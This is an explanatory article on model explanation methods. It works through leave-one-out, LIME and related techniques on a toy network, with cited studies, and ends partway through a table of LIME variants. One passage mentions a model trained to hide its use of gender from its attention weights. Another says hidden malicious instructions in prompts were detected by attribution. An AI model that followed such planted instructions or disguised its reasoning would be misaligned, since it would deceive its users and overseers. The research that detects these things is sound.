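# Black-box attribution and internal interpretability methods: what each needs and what it can claim about a model

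## What an explanation method is given and what it explains

An explanation method for a machine-learning model is a procedure for finding out why the model produces a particular output, or what happens inside it as it does so. These methods are needed because training automatically sets millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the network turned down one loan application and approved the next. Researchers commonly use eight methods: leave-one-out, LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, layerwise relevance propagation, activation maximisation, probing and causal tracing. Some require only the ability to run the model, while others also require access to its internals.

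The eight methods do not all explain the same thing, though their results are all called "explanations". In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) collected definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from a dozen works and found no agreement. Depending on the author, an explanation was an assignment of causal responsibility, a simpler approximation of the original model, or the set of features that contributed to a decision. Methods that start from such different definitions address different problems, so comparing them requires first establishing what each one is given and what its result explains.

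### Models, units and gradients

A model is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers. The input numbers may be values in a table (age, income), the brightness of pixels, or words converted into numbers. An input feature is any part of the input that an explanation method scores separately, such as a word, a pixel, an image patch or a table column. A classifier usually returns a probability for each class, and its label is the class with the highest probability.

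A neural network computes its output in layers of units, also called neurons. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The unit's output is called its activation for that input, and the activations in a layer form a vector. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with the input.

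A network with three inputs and three hidden units is small enough to work through by hand, and it can illustrate all eight methods:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h3 = ReLU(x3)
y  = h1 − h2 + 0.5·h3
```

The input (1,1,1) gives activations h = (2,1,1) and output y = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The input (0,0,0) gives y = 0 and is the reference input, which represents features being absent. If each of the three inputs is 0 or 1, there are eight cases.

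| x1, x2, x3 | h1, h2, h3 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 |

On these inputs the network computes "x1 or x2", plus half of x3. The unit h1 counts how many of x1 and x2 are on, and h2 removes the extra count when both are. Either x1 or x2 alone is enough to make "x1 or x2" true, so it is hard to say how much credit each deserves.

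The middle column of the table can't be worked out from the other two. A different network, y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + 0.5·ReLU(x3), gives the same output in all eight cases but computes it with different units. (The two networks differ on other inputs. At (0.5, 0.5, 0), the example network gives 1 and the other gives 0.5.) Differences in internal computation matter a good deal in large models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can behave identically while one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

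Several methods also use gradients. The gradient of an output lists, for each input number, how fast the output would change if that number rose slightly. The function 3a − b has the gradient (3, −1) everywhere, but a neural network's gradient usually depends on the input. Software computes the gradient for all the input features together by running the network forwards once and then working backwards through the layers. Removing features one at a time takes at least one run per feature, so for an image with many thousands of pixels the gradient takes far less computation.

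### Inside a transformer

Much of the recent work on model internals concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Millière and Buckner) gives the example of "Camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". Each token becomes a vector, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The running total is called the residual stream. This way of describing transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

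The components that add to the residual stream are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. For every token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each position it can draw on, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and maps it back into the residual stream. In a model that generates text, a head can draw only on the current and earlier positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). An MLP layer is built much like the example network: a weighted sum, a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and another weighted sum.

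Leaving aside some rescaling steps, one layer of a transformer therefore does this:

```
stream after = stream before + attention output + MLP output
```

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this account in full. Because each vector can be identified by its layer and position, an experimenter can select one, such as the residual stream after layer 12 at the fourth token, and record it or overwrite it with another vector before letting the run continue.

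### Four questions and eight methods

Suppose a model has labelled a film review as positive. Someone may ask which words mattered for that label, or what one unit in the network responds to. They may also ask what information a layer holds, for instance whether the review's tense can be recovered from its activations, or which internal states produced the label.

Five of the eight methods address which inputs mattered. Leave-one-out removes one input feature and records how much the output changes. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near that input. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between the output and a reference output among the features. A saliency map shows the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, often as a picture. Layerwise relevance propagation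 starts from the output score and passes it back through the layers until all of it is assigned to the input features. Each of these methods returns an input attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to one output, under some definition of contribution. Because the definitions differ, the scores can differ for the same model and input without any error.

The other questions have one method each. Activation maximisation searches for an input that maximises a chosen unit's activation, which suggests what the unit responds to. Probing tests what information a layer holds by training a small classifier, the probe, to predict a chosen property from the layer's activations. Causal tracing tests which internal states produced an output by corrupting the input, restoring selected states from the original run, and measuring how much of the original output returns.

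Another common way to divide the field is by what receives credit for an output: the input features, the training examples, or the model's internal components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this division and argues that separate research communities reinvented perturbation, gradients and linear approximation for all three. The techniques do overlap, and some share names even when the procedures differ. In work on training data, "leave-one-out" means retraining the model without one training example, rather than deleting a word from an input. Causal tracing belongs with the component methods. Probing and activation maximisation fit the scheme poorly because neither assigns credit for a particular output.

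### What the user can reach

Access comes in steps, and the example network shows what each step adds.

| Access | What the user gets | Example network at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only (black-box) | The chosen class | Whether y exceeds some threshold |
| Probabilities or scores (black-box) | How strongly the model favours each class | y = 1.5 |
| Gradients (white-box) | How the output would respond to small changes | The rate of change of y in x1, x2 and x3 |
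| Reading activations (white-box) | The numbers inside during a run | h = (2,1,1) |
| Changing activations (white-box) | The output after an edit partway through | Set h2 to another value, then compute y |

Black-box access lets the user only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the user can also read gradients, weights or activations, and sometimes change activations during a run. Black-box access to probabilities reveals much more than access to labels alone. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70, a user who sees only the label won't detect the change.

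Many authors add a "grey-box" level, but they define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for limited access to internals, and counts log-probabilities (the logarithms of the output probabilities) as an example alongside activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses it for a method that needs the model's next-token scores but no internals, and adds that some commercial services return these scores only for the few most likely tokens. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but not the model's weights. Naming what a user can obtain is therefore safer than relying on a colour label.

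"Black box" and "white box" describe a user's access to a model, so the same network can be a black box to one person and a white box to another. The company that trains a model can inspect everything in it, but outsiders usually cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. People also call neural networks "black boxes" more loosely to mean that nobody understands them. In that sense, a network can be a black box even to someone who has all its weights.

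The division between black-box and white-box access also doesn't sort the methods neatly. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of over 110 methods for language models, lists intervention, which means changing something and measuring the effect on the output, under both kinds of access. Deleting a word requires only black-box access, whereas switching off a neuron requires white-box access. The game-theoretic rule behind SHAP can divide credit among input features using only the model's outputs, and a variant called Neuron Shapley divides it among units inside the network. If the input consists of numbers that can be changed slightly, a black-box user can even estimate a gradient by nudging each one in turn and comparing the scores.

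### What data a method needs

An explanation method needs data as well as access to the model. A saliency map or a relevance map needs one input, the one whose output it explains. LIME also starts from one input and generates the rest of its data by altering that input.

Leave-one-out and SHAP need something to put in place of a missing feature, because most models cannot run on an incomplete input. This replacement is the reference input, often called a baseline or background, and it can be a single input or a sample of inputs. For the example network, it is (0,0,0). For a photograph, it might be a grey square over part of the image, and for a table of loan applicants, it might be a sample of other applicants. The user chooses the reference input, and the scores depend on that choice.

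Probing requires many inputs, each labelled with the property that the probe is to predict. Causal tracing uses matched pairs of inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", or a sentence and a copy with noise added to some of its words. The clean run uses the original input, and the corrupted run uses an altered input for which the model no longer gives the original output. Activation maximisation does not need a dataset because it constructs its own input, but it does need a starting point.

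### From a result to a claim

A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs. People easily mistake one for the other. If an attribution gives the word "dreadful" a high score in one review, that does not show that the model relies on "dreadful" in general. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the general claim requires choosing a population of inputs, removing the feature from each, and averaging the change in output. They also recommend checking whether the result holds when the feature is removed in a different way. Probing has the opposite limitation, because a probe's accuracy describes a layer over a whole dataset and does not explain why the model gave any single answer.

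Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A complete copy of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation made by asking people which words they themselves would rely on would be perfectly plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model. They also describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Anyone who took the attention weights as an explanation would have thought the model was free of gender bias. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) suggest in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

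An odd-looking explanation is ambiguous for the same reason. If the highest scores for a film review fall on "the" and "a", the method may have gone wrong, or the model may really be using those words. People asked to rate the explanation cannot tell which, because they do not know how the model works either. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the features with the highest scores and checking that the output drops. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third standard, whether the explanation is useful to the person receiving it, and concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. The example network does not have this problem, because anyone can check an explanation of it against four lines of arithmetic.

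The last distinction is between correlational and causal evidence. Correlational evidence comes from watching the model run, and causal evidence from intervening. Joshi and colleagues use the case of a probe that predicts a text's sentiment from the activations of layer 12 with 92% accuracy. That result supports the statement that sentiment is decodable from layer 12. It does not show that the model uses the information, and language models do carry information they have no use for: Lyu and colleagues cite work which found tense and number encoded in models whose task did not depend on either. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments one might work out the word from the ripples, and the pond would still not be representing the word. (What a network must do before one can say that it represents something is a longer story,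 which belongs with probing.)

To get causal evidence, the experimenter changes an activation, lets the run finish and compares the outputs. This fits the account of causation that Millière and Buckner take from the philosophy of science, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. The result supports a claim about that change on the inputs tested. It does not show that the altered component is *the* mechanism, because another component might produce the same effect.

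Input attribution is hard to place in this division. Joshi and colleagues class it as associational because it does not intervene on the process that generates the data, yet elsewhere in the same paper they count changing a prompt as an intervention. Both descriptions make sense once it is clear whether a claim is about the model or the world. Deleting a word and rerunning the model is an experiment on the model, and it shows how that deletion affects that output. But if a loan model's score falls when the income column changes, this does not show whether higher incomes cause people to repay. Because the experiment changes only the input, it also does not show how the effect passes through the network.

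## Leave-one-out: removing one input at a time

Leave-one-out scores an input feature by how much the output changes when a replacement takes its place:

```
score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)
```

Here f(x) is the output for the original input, such as the probability of one class. A positive score means the output is higher with the original feature than with its replacement.

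The user runs the model on one row of a table of loan applicants, replaces the applicant's income with a reference value, runs the model again and subtracts one output from the other. The user then restores the income and repeats this for the next column. In a photograph, changing one pixel rarely affects the output, so the feature is usually a patch. Zeiler and Fergus introduced this version, called occlusion, in 2014. As Zhang and colleagues describe, they covered parts of an image with grey squares and measured how the prediction changed. Colouring each patch by the change it caused gives a map of the regions that mattered. For text, the features may be words or sentences. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) calls the method "erasure" and applies it to words and also to hidden units inside the network.

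Leave-one-out on input features needs only black-box access, preferably to scores or probabilities rather than labels, and works on any architecture. It requires one input and a replacement for each feature, and the model runs once on the original input and once per feature. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches has 196 patches, so it takes 197 runs.

### Redundant inputs

For the example network at (1,1,1), with 0 as the replacement, the results are:

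| Replaced by 0 | Remaining input | y | Drop from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 together | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The leave-one-out scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 0, 0 and 0.5. These scores don't rank the inputs as causes, since x1 and x2 together account for twice as much of the output as x3. Each of the two scores zero because the other keeps the output the same when it is removed. At (1,0,1), where x2 is already off, x1 scores 1.

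The scores also sum to only 0.5, although the output is 1.5 above its value at the reference input. In other cases, the sum is too large. If the output were the unit h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which needs both inputs, removing either one at (1,1,1) would lower it from 1 to 0, so the two scores would sum to 2 for an output of 1. Leave-one-out scores are guaranteed to sum to the output's change from the reference input only if each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others.

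Removing features in pairs would expose the redundancy in the example, but 100 features make 4,950 pairs, and three features can be redundant as well. (SHAP deals with this by averaging over all subsets.)

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Jevidence* of how much redundancy matters. They used language models as classifiers that read a document and a question and choose one of several fixed answers. They removed each sentence, table row or header in turn and checked whether human annotators had marked the highest-scoring one as evidence. For comparison, they trained a linear model to predict the leave-one-out scores from attention weights. On questions where removing a single marked unit moved the answer's probability, leave-one-out picked marked evidence almost as often as the linear model, trailing by 1.2 percentage points on one classifier and 4.6 on another.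 On the remaining questions, it trailed by 20 to 30 points on the first classifier and 34 to 42 on the second.

For some of the remaining questions, only removing all the marked units together had an effect, as with x1 and x2. But the model could answer others without the document. For those, a score near zero is correct whatever the annotators marked, so the gap overstates how badly leave-one-out describes the model.

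### Choosing a replacement

No replacement value simply means "absent". An income of 0 describes an applicant who earns nothing, which probably makes a loan model less likely to approve them. The average income is less extreme, but a column such as "country" has no average. Resampling draws the replacement from other applicants and averages the outputs over several draws, which requires more runs. It can also produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment.

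To remove part of a text, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes it outright and mentions a placeholder as an alternative. The input still looks like ordinary text after a whole sentence is deleted, but less so after a single word is. Deleting a word can also leave a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning. If "not" is deleted from "not good", the score compares a negative opinion with a positive one. Replacing the word with a special mask token avoids this, but is a natural choice only for models trained with such tokens.

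*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages the probability of the model's response over every token that could fill the slot, instead of picking a single replacement. It weights each token by its probability under the model, given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's original probability to this average. Computing it requires next-token probabilities and a sum over the whole vocabulary.

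A feature that already equals its replacement always scores zero. If the replacement is black, a black patch scores zero even if the model relies on its being black. In the example network at (1,1,0), x3 scores 0 when the replacement is 0 and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when the replacement is 1.

More seriously, the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Few training photographs have a grey square in the middle, and the model's output may change because of the square itself as well as the loss of what it covers. Training does little to determine what a model does on such inputs. The second network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + 0.5·ReLU(x3), matches the example network on all normal inputs, where every value is 0 or 1. Suppose the user marks a missing value with −1, as some databases do, and removes x1 at (1,1,1). The example network's output falls to 0.5,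 giving x1 a score of 1, while the second network's output rises to 2.5, giving x1 a score of −1.

A language model can also react to the edit itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answered from retrieved passages or from memory, meaning what they had learned in training. They replaced a fact in the passages with a false one, asked the question again, and counted an answer as coming from memory if it kept the original fact. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share from memory was 8.5% when they moved a date by 2 to 5 years, 13.3% for 18 to 40 years, and 17.6% for 120 to 200 years. The questions were the same, so the measured reliance on memory depended on how implausible the replacement was. In about a quarter of this model's cases, the answer gave both the false date from the passages and the true one, and said the source looked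 wrong.

A leave-one-out score supports a causal claim about how the model's output changes when one input is replaced with a specific value and the others stay fixed, such as "replacing x3 with 0 lowers y by 0.5 when x1 and x2 are 1." A score of zero for x1 shows only that replacing x1 with 0 doesn't change y when x2 and x3 are 1, not that the model ignores x1.

### Scoring passages in a language model's prompt

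Leave-one-out has found a new use in systems that give a language model retrieved documents along with a question. A user may want to know which passages led to the answer, a problem that Cohen-Wang and colleagues named context attribution. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a passage as

```
log p(response | question, all passages)
  − log p(response | question, all passages except this one)
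```

After each removal, the model computes the probability of the original response instead of writing a new one. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that removing the passage halves that probability.

With hundreds of sentences to score, this can cost far more than producing the response did. Liu and colleagues tested several shortcuts on models with about 70 billion parameters. These are their results for Llama 3.1:

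| Shortcut | How it works | Speed-up | Agreement with exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | Reuses the keys and values already computed for the text before the removed passage | 1.6× measured | Nearly identical |
| Smaller model | Computes the probability of the large model's response with a model of 1 to 8 billion parameters | Roughly the ratio of the model sizes | Correlation of 0.88 (1 billion) to 0.94 (8 billion) |
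| Paragraphs first | Removes whole paragraphs, then single sentences from the highest-scoring ones | For long texts, roughly the number of sentences per paragraph | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |

Combining shortcuts made the computation more than 300 times faster than before, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. The 0.97 correlation also suggests that sentences within a paragraph uncommonly duplicated one another on this dataset (HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia paragraphs). If they often had, the paragraph's score would have exceeded the sum of theirs, as with x1 and x2. The correlation does not measure duplication across paragraphs. When a smaller model does all the scoring, the scores measure changes in that model, so a claim about the large one depends on the correlation.

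ContextCite needs fewer runs than leave-one-out because it removes random subsets of sentences and fits a linear surrogate model to the resulting probabilities, much as LIME does. In one example, it used 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out needs 98 removals. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out at predicting the effect of removing random sets of sentences. One likely reason is that some random deletions remove a sentence's duplicate, which makes the sentence's own effect visible. When malicious instructions were deliberately hidden in a document, the method also ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

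In theory, the number of model evaluations needed to estimate every leave-one-out score to a fixed accuracy need not grow with the length of the prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, assuming "stability", which roughly means that the corrections for curvature and for interactions between passages shrink fast enough. Their algorithm turns down the attention to many passages at once by random amounts, then uses gradients and higher derivatives to separate the effects, so it needs white-box access. The only test was a 12-passage prompt on a model with one billion parameters. The corrections did shrink there, but Liaw and colleagues say that for so few passages it may be quicker to remove each one.

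Faster computation doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If a language model learned a fact in training, it can still give the same answer after the passage containing that fact is deleted, because deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove what the model remembers. Abbas and colleagues tested whether leave-one-out scores could separate answers taken from passages from answers taken from memory, using their edited-fact experiment as the standard. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, leave-one-out achieved between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the whole context achieved an average of 0.79.

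Leave-one-out is harder with closed models, because many commercial services return text without probabilities. The user then has to delete a sentence, have the model write a new response and judge how far the two texts differ, though responses can vary between runs even when the prompt is the same. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead collect 20,000 responses once and train a small separate model to pick out the influential prompt sentences, so each explanation takes no further queries. They calculate that this saves queries after 20 prompts compared with a version of LIME that makes 1,000 queries per prompt. Their prompts average about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out takes only about 15 queries per prompt, and the trained model would save queries over it only after some 1,300 prompts.

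To check accuracy, Rezaee and colleagues had the target model write new responses from the selected sentences alone and from everything else, then measured how much better the first set preserved the original statement. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the difference was 0.108 for the trained model and 0.123 for leave-one-out with access to probabilities. They ran this test only on open models, so it is uncertain how well the method works on closed ones. The method's scores are also predictions of influence, whereas leave-one-out measures an actual change.

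### Removing a training example

Leave-one-out can also mean retraining the model without one training example. This shows how a prediction depends on that example, but not which part of the input mattered. It requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model once for each example scored. Because training usually involves randomness, two runs on identical data can differ, so one retraining may not be enough to isolate a small effect.

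Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to modern models in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. They start from the trained model and calculate how its parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less:

```
change in parameters ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · g
```

Here n is the number of training examples, and g is the gradient of the removed example's loss (its error) with respect to the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of a test output gives the estimated change in that output.

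Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the average of its training values, 2, 4 and 9, and so returns 5. Retraining without the 9 gives 3, a change of −2. With half the squared error as the loss, g = 5 − 9 = −4 and H = 1, so the influence function estimates a change of −4/3. That estimate is a third too small, but with a thousand examples the estimate for any one of them is within 0.1% of the exact change.

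Neural networks are harder because the Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. The derivation also assumes a convex loss, meaning one with a single valley, and neural network losses aren't convex. Liu et al. cite Basu et al. and Bae et al., who have questioned how reliable the estimates are. Exact retraining avoids these approximations but can still miss the effect of redundant examples. If the training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change almost nothing, even if deleting both would change the model's behavior.

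## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which removes input features in random combinations instead of one at a time, and then fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Because some combinations leave out both of two redundant features, LIME can detect effects that leave-one-out misses.

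### The algorithm

The user first divides the input into parts that a person can understand and that can each be on or off. For text, the parts are usually words. For images, they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and switching one off turns it grey. A list of ones and zeros then describes any altered copy of the input, with all ones for the original. LIME proceeds as follows:

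1. Pick at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones.
2. Build the altered input and run the model on it.
3. Give the result a weight that depends on how close the altered input is to the original.
4. After many repetitions, often thousands, fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the lists of ones and zeros.

The weight of an altered copy z is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues used cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. A small σ gives substantial weight only to copies with few removals, while a large σ weights all copies almost equally.

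The explanation is the surrogate model g, from a chosen family of simple models, that minimises

```
L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),   where   L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²
```

Here f(z) is the complex model's output for the altered input, and g(z′) is the surrogate's prediction from the corresponding list of ones and zeros. L adds up the squared differences between the two, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. Ω penalises the surrogate's complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity if more than K coefficients are non-zero, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features takes too long, so they select K features with Lasso instead, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many coefficients to zero. They then refit the surrogate on the selected features without the penalty.

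LIME needs only black-box access, so it works on any architecture. It works best with the model's output probabilities but can also use labels coded as 0 and 1. To explain a prediction, it needs the input and a way of dividing it into parts. The running time depends on the number of altered copies of the input and how long the model takes on each. In 2016, using 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

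LIME needs extra data to explain predictions on tables, because a number such as income has no obvious "off" state. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the standard software's solution in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software uses a training set to divide each column into four bins with equal shares of the data. For each altered row, it picks a random bin in every column and draws a value from that bin. A feature counts as on if its value is in the same bin as the original. Each score therefore applies to a statement such as "income is between 30,000 and 45,000". Two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them different outputs. The software also draws each column separately, so it produces the same kinds of impossible applicants as resampling does in leave-one-out.

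### How the kernel width changes the scores

The example network at (1,1,1) has only eight on/off combinations, so LIME can use all of them without sampling. Suppose each removed feature multiplies a combination's weight by λ, a number between 0 and 1. This is the kernel above with D² equal to the number of removed features and λ = exp(−1/σ²). With no limit on the number of features, the weighted fit gives

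```
coefficient of x1 = coefficient of x2 = λ/(1+λ)
coefficient of x3 = 0.5
```

Removing x1 lowers the output by 1, but only when x2 is also off. The combinations with x2 off make up λ/(1+λ) of the total weight, so the average effect of x1 is also λ/(1+λ). Removing x3 always lowers the output by 0.5.

| λ | x1 and x2, each | x3 | Surrogate's error at (1,1,1) | Surrogate's error with x1 and x2 both off | R² |
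|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (narrow kernel) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 1 (widest kernel) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

R² is the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for, with 1 for a perfect fit. A very narrow kernel gives almost the same scores as leave-one-out, under which x1 and x2 don't matter. The widest kernel makes all three features equally important. Both results are correct averages, but over different sets of removals. R² doesn't settle which to use, since it is almost the same for λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 while the scores for x1 and x2 differ by a factor of more than five. (SHAP fits a similar regression with a different set of weights.)

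LIME's default kernel for table rows is wide, so its explanations are much less local than its name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg give the kernel's weight as exp(−k/(1.5d)) for a row in which k of the d features have changed bins. Even a row with every feature changed gets a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51. For three features, the kernel corresponds to λ = 0.80, which would give x1 and x2 a score of 0.44 each.

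In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed that a badly chosen width can hide an important feature. Their model was 10x1 − 10x2, and it ignored its eight other inputs. At a width of 1, LIME gave x1 a coefficient of about 11.4 and x2 one of about −4.1, although both matter equally to the model. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 dropped to zero.

That analysis used a simplified version of LIME, which based the weights on actual distances instead of the number of changed bins. Garreau and von Luxburg later proved that, with the standard weights, the width doesn't affect the explanation of a linear model. It still matters for other models. When they explained a nonlinear model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied. They recommend a large width, partly because very small widths push all the coefficients towards zero.

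The number of bins can also hide a feature's effect. In one test on a linear model, changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. With five bins, each of the input's values lay in the middle bin of its column, where the average value was about the same as the average over the other bins. Being in the middle bin therefore made almost no difference to the average output.

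### The original evidence

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew. They trained classifiers to label book and DVD reviews, limited each classifier to using at most ten words per review, and checked how many of those words LIME found. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them for both logistic regression and decision trees. A procedure that removed one word at a time did badly on the decision trees, because changing a single word often has no effect on their predictions.

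Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known text example is a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly, but LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of the suspicious words reached 69.0% on the web pages, though it did worse on the original test. This is good evidence that the words were a problem, because the web pages provided a check that didn't depend on LIME.

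People with no training in machine learning could use the explanations to improve this classifier. Over three rounds, crowd workers looked at explanations of ten posts and marked words to delete, and the retrained classifiers became more accurate on the web pages. They improved more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random. SP-LIME selects inputs whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible. The result is a broader view of the model, but still a collection of local explanations.

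In another study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

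| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but no comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, and some students might have thought of snow on a second look. The study also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether the explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or just make them more suspicious.

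### Unstable scores and poor fits

Since LIME picks its altered copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*. They made artificial data with eight features. The first three determined which of six rules applied, and each rule used its own three features to set the label. They trained a random forest and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each rule's region, recording the top three features each time. Different runs sometimes selected different features. LIME also tended to select the features that determined the rule, even where other features set the label.

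In one region, LIME found the features that set the label once the altered copies were drawn from a range a tenth as wide. This suggests that the forest had learned the rule there and that the wider sampling had hidden it. In the other regions, the forest may not have learned the rule, in which case LIME was right not to report it. LIME's instability also varied between cases. For one newsgroup post, it chose the same three words every time, and its explanations of a model of criminal risk scores changed little between runs.

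Using more samples makes an explanation more repeatable. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. The random error shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes about four times as many model runs. Extra samples don't correct a poor choice of width or bins.

Even with unlimited samples, a linear surrogate can fit badly. No linear model can express "x1 or x2" exactly, which is why the surrogate for the example network is off by 0.25 in every case when λ = 1. Researchers have proposed many variants of LIME to deal with instability and poor fit. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares a number of them, including these:

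| Variant | Change to LIME | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| GLIME | Samples differently, for more stable scores and a better local fit | The surrogate is still a simple linear model |
| BayLIME | Combines the samples with prior knowledge, for more consistent scores | Wrong prior knowledge can bias them |
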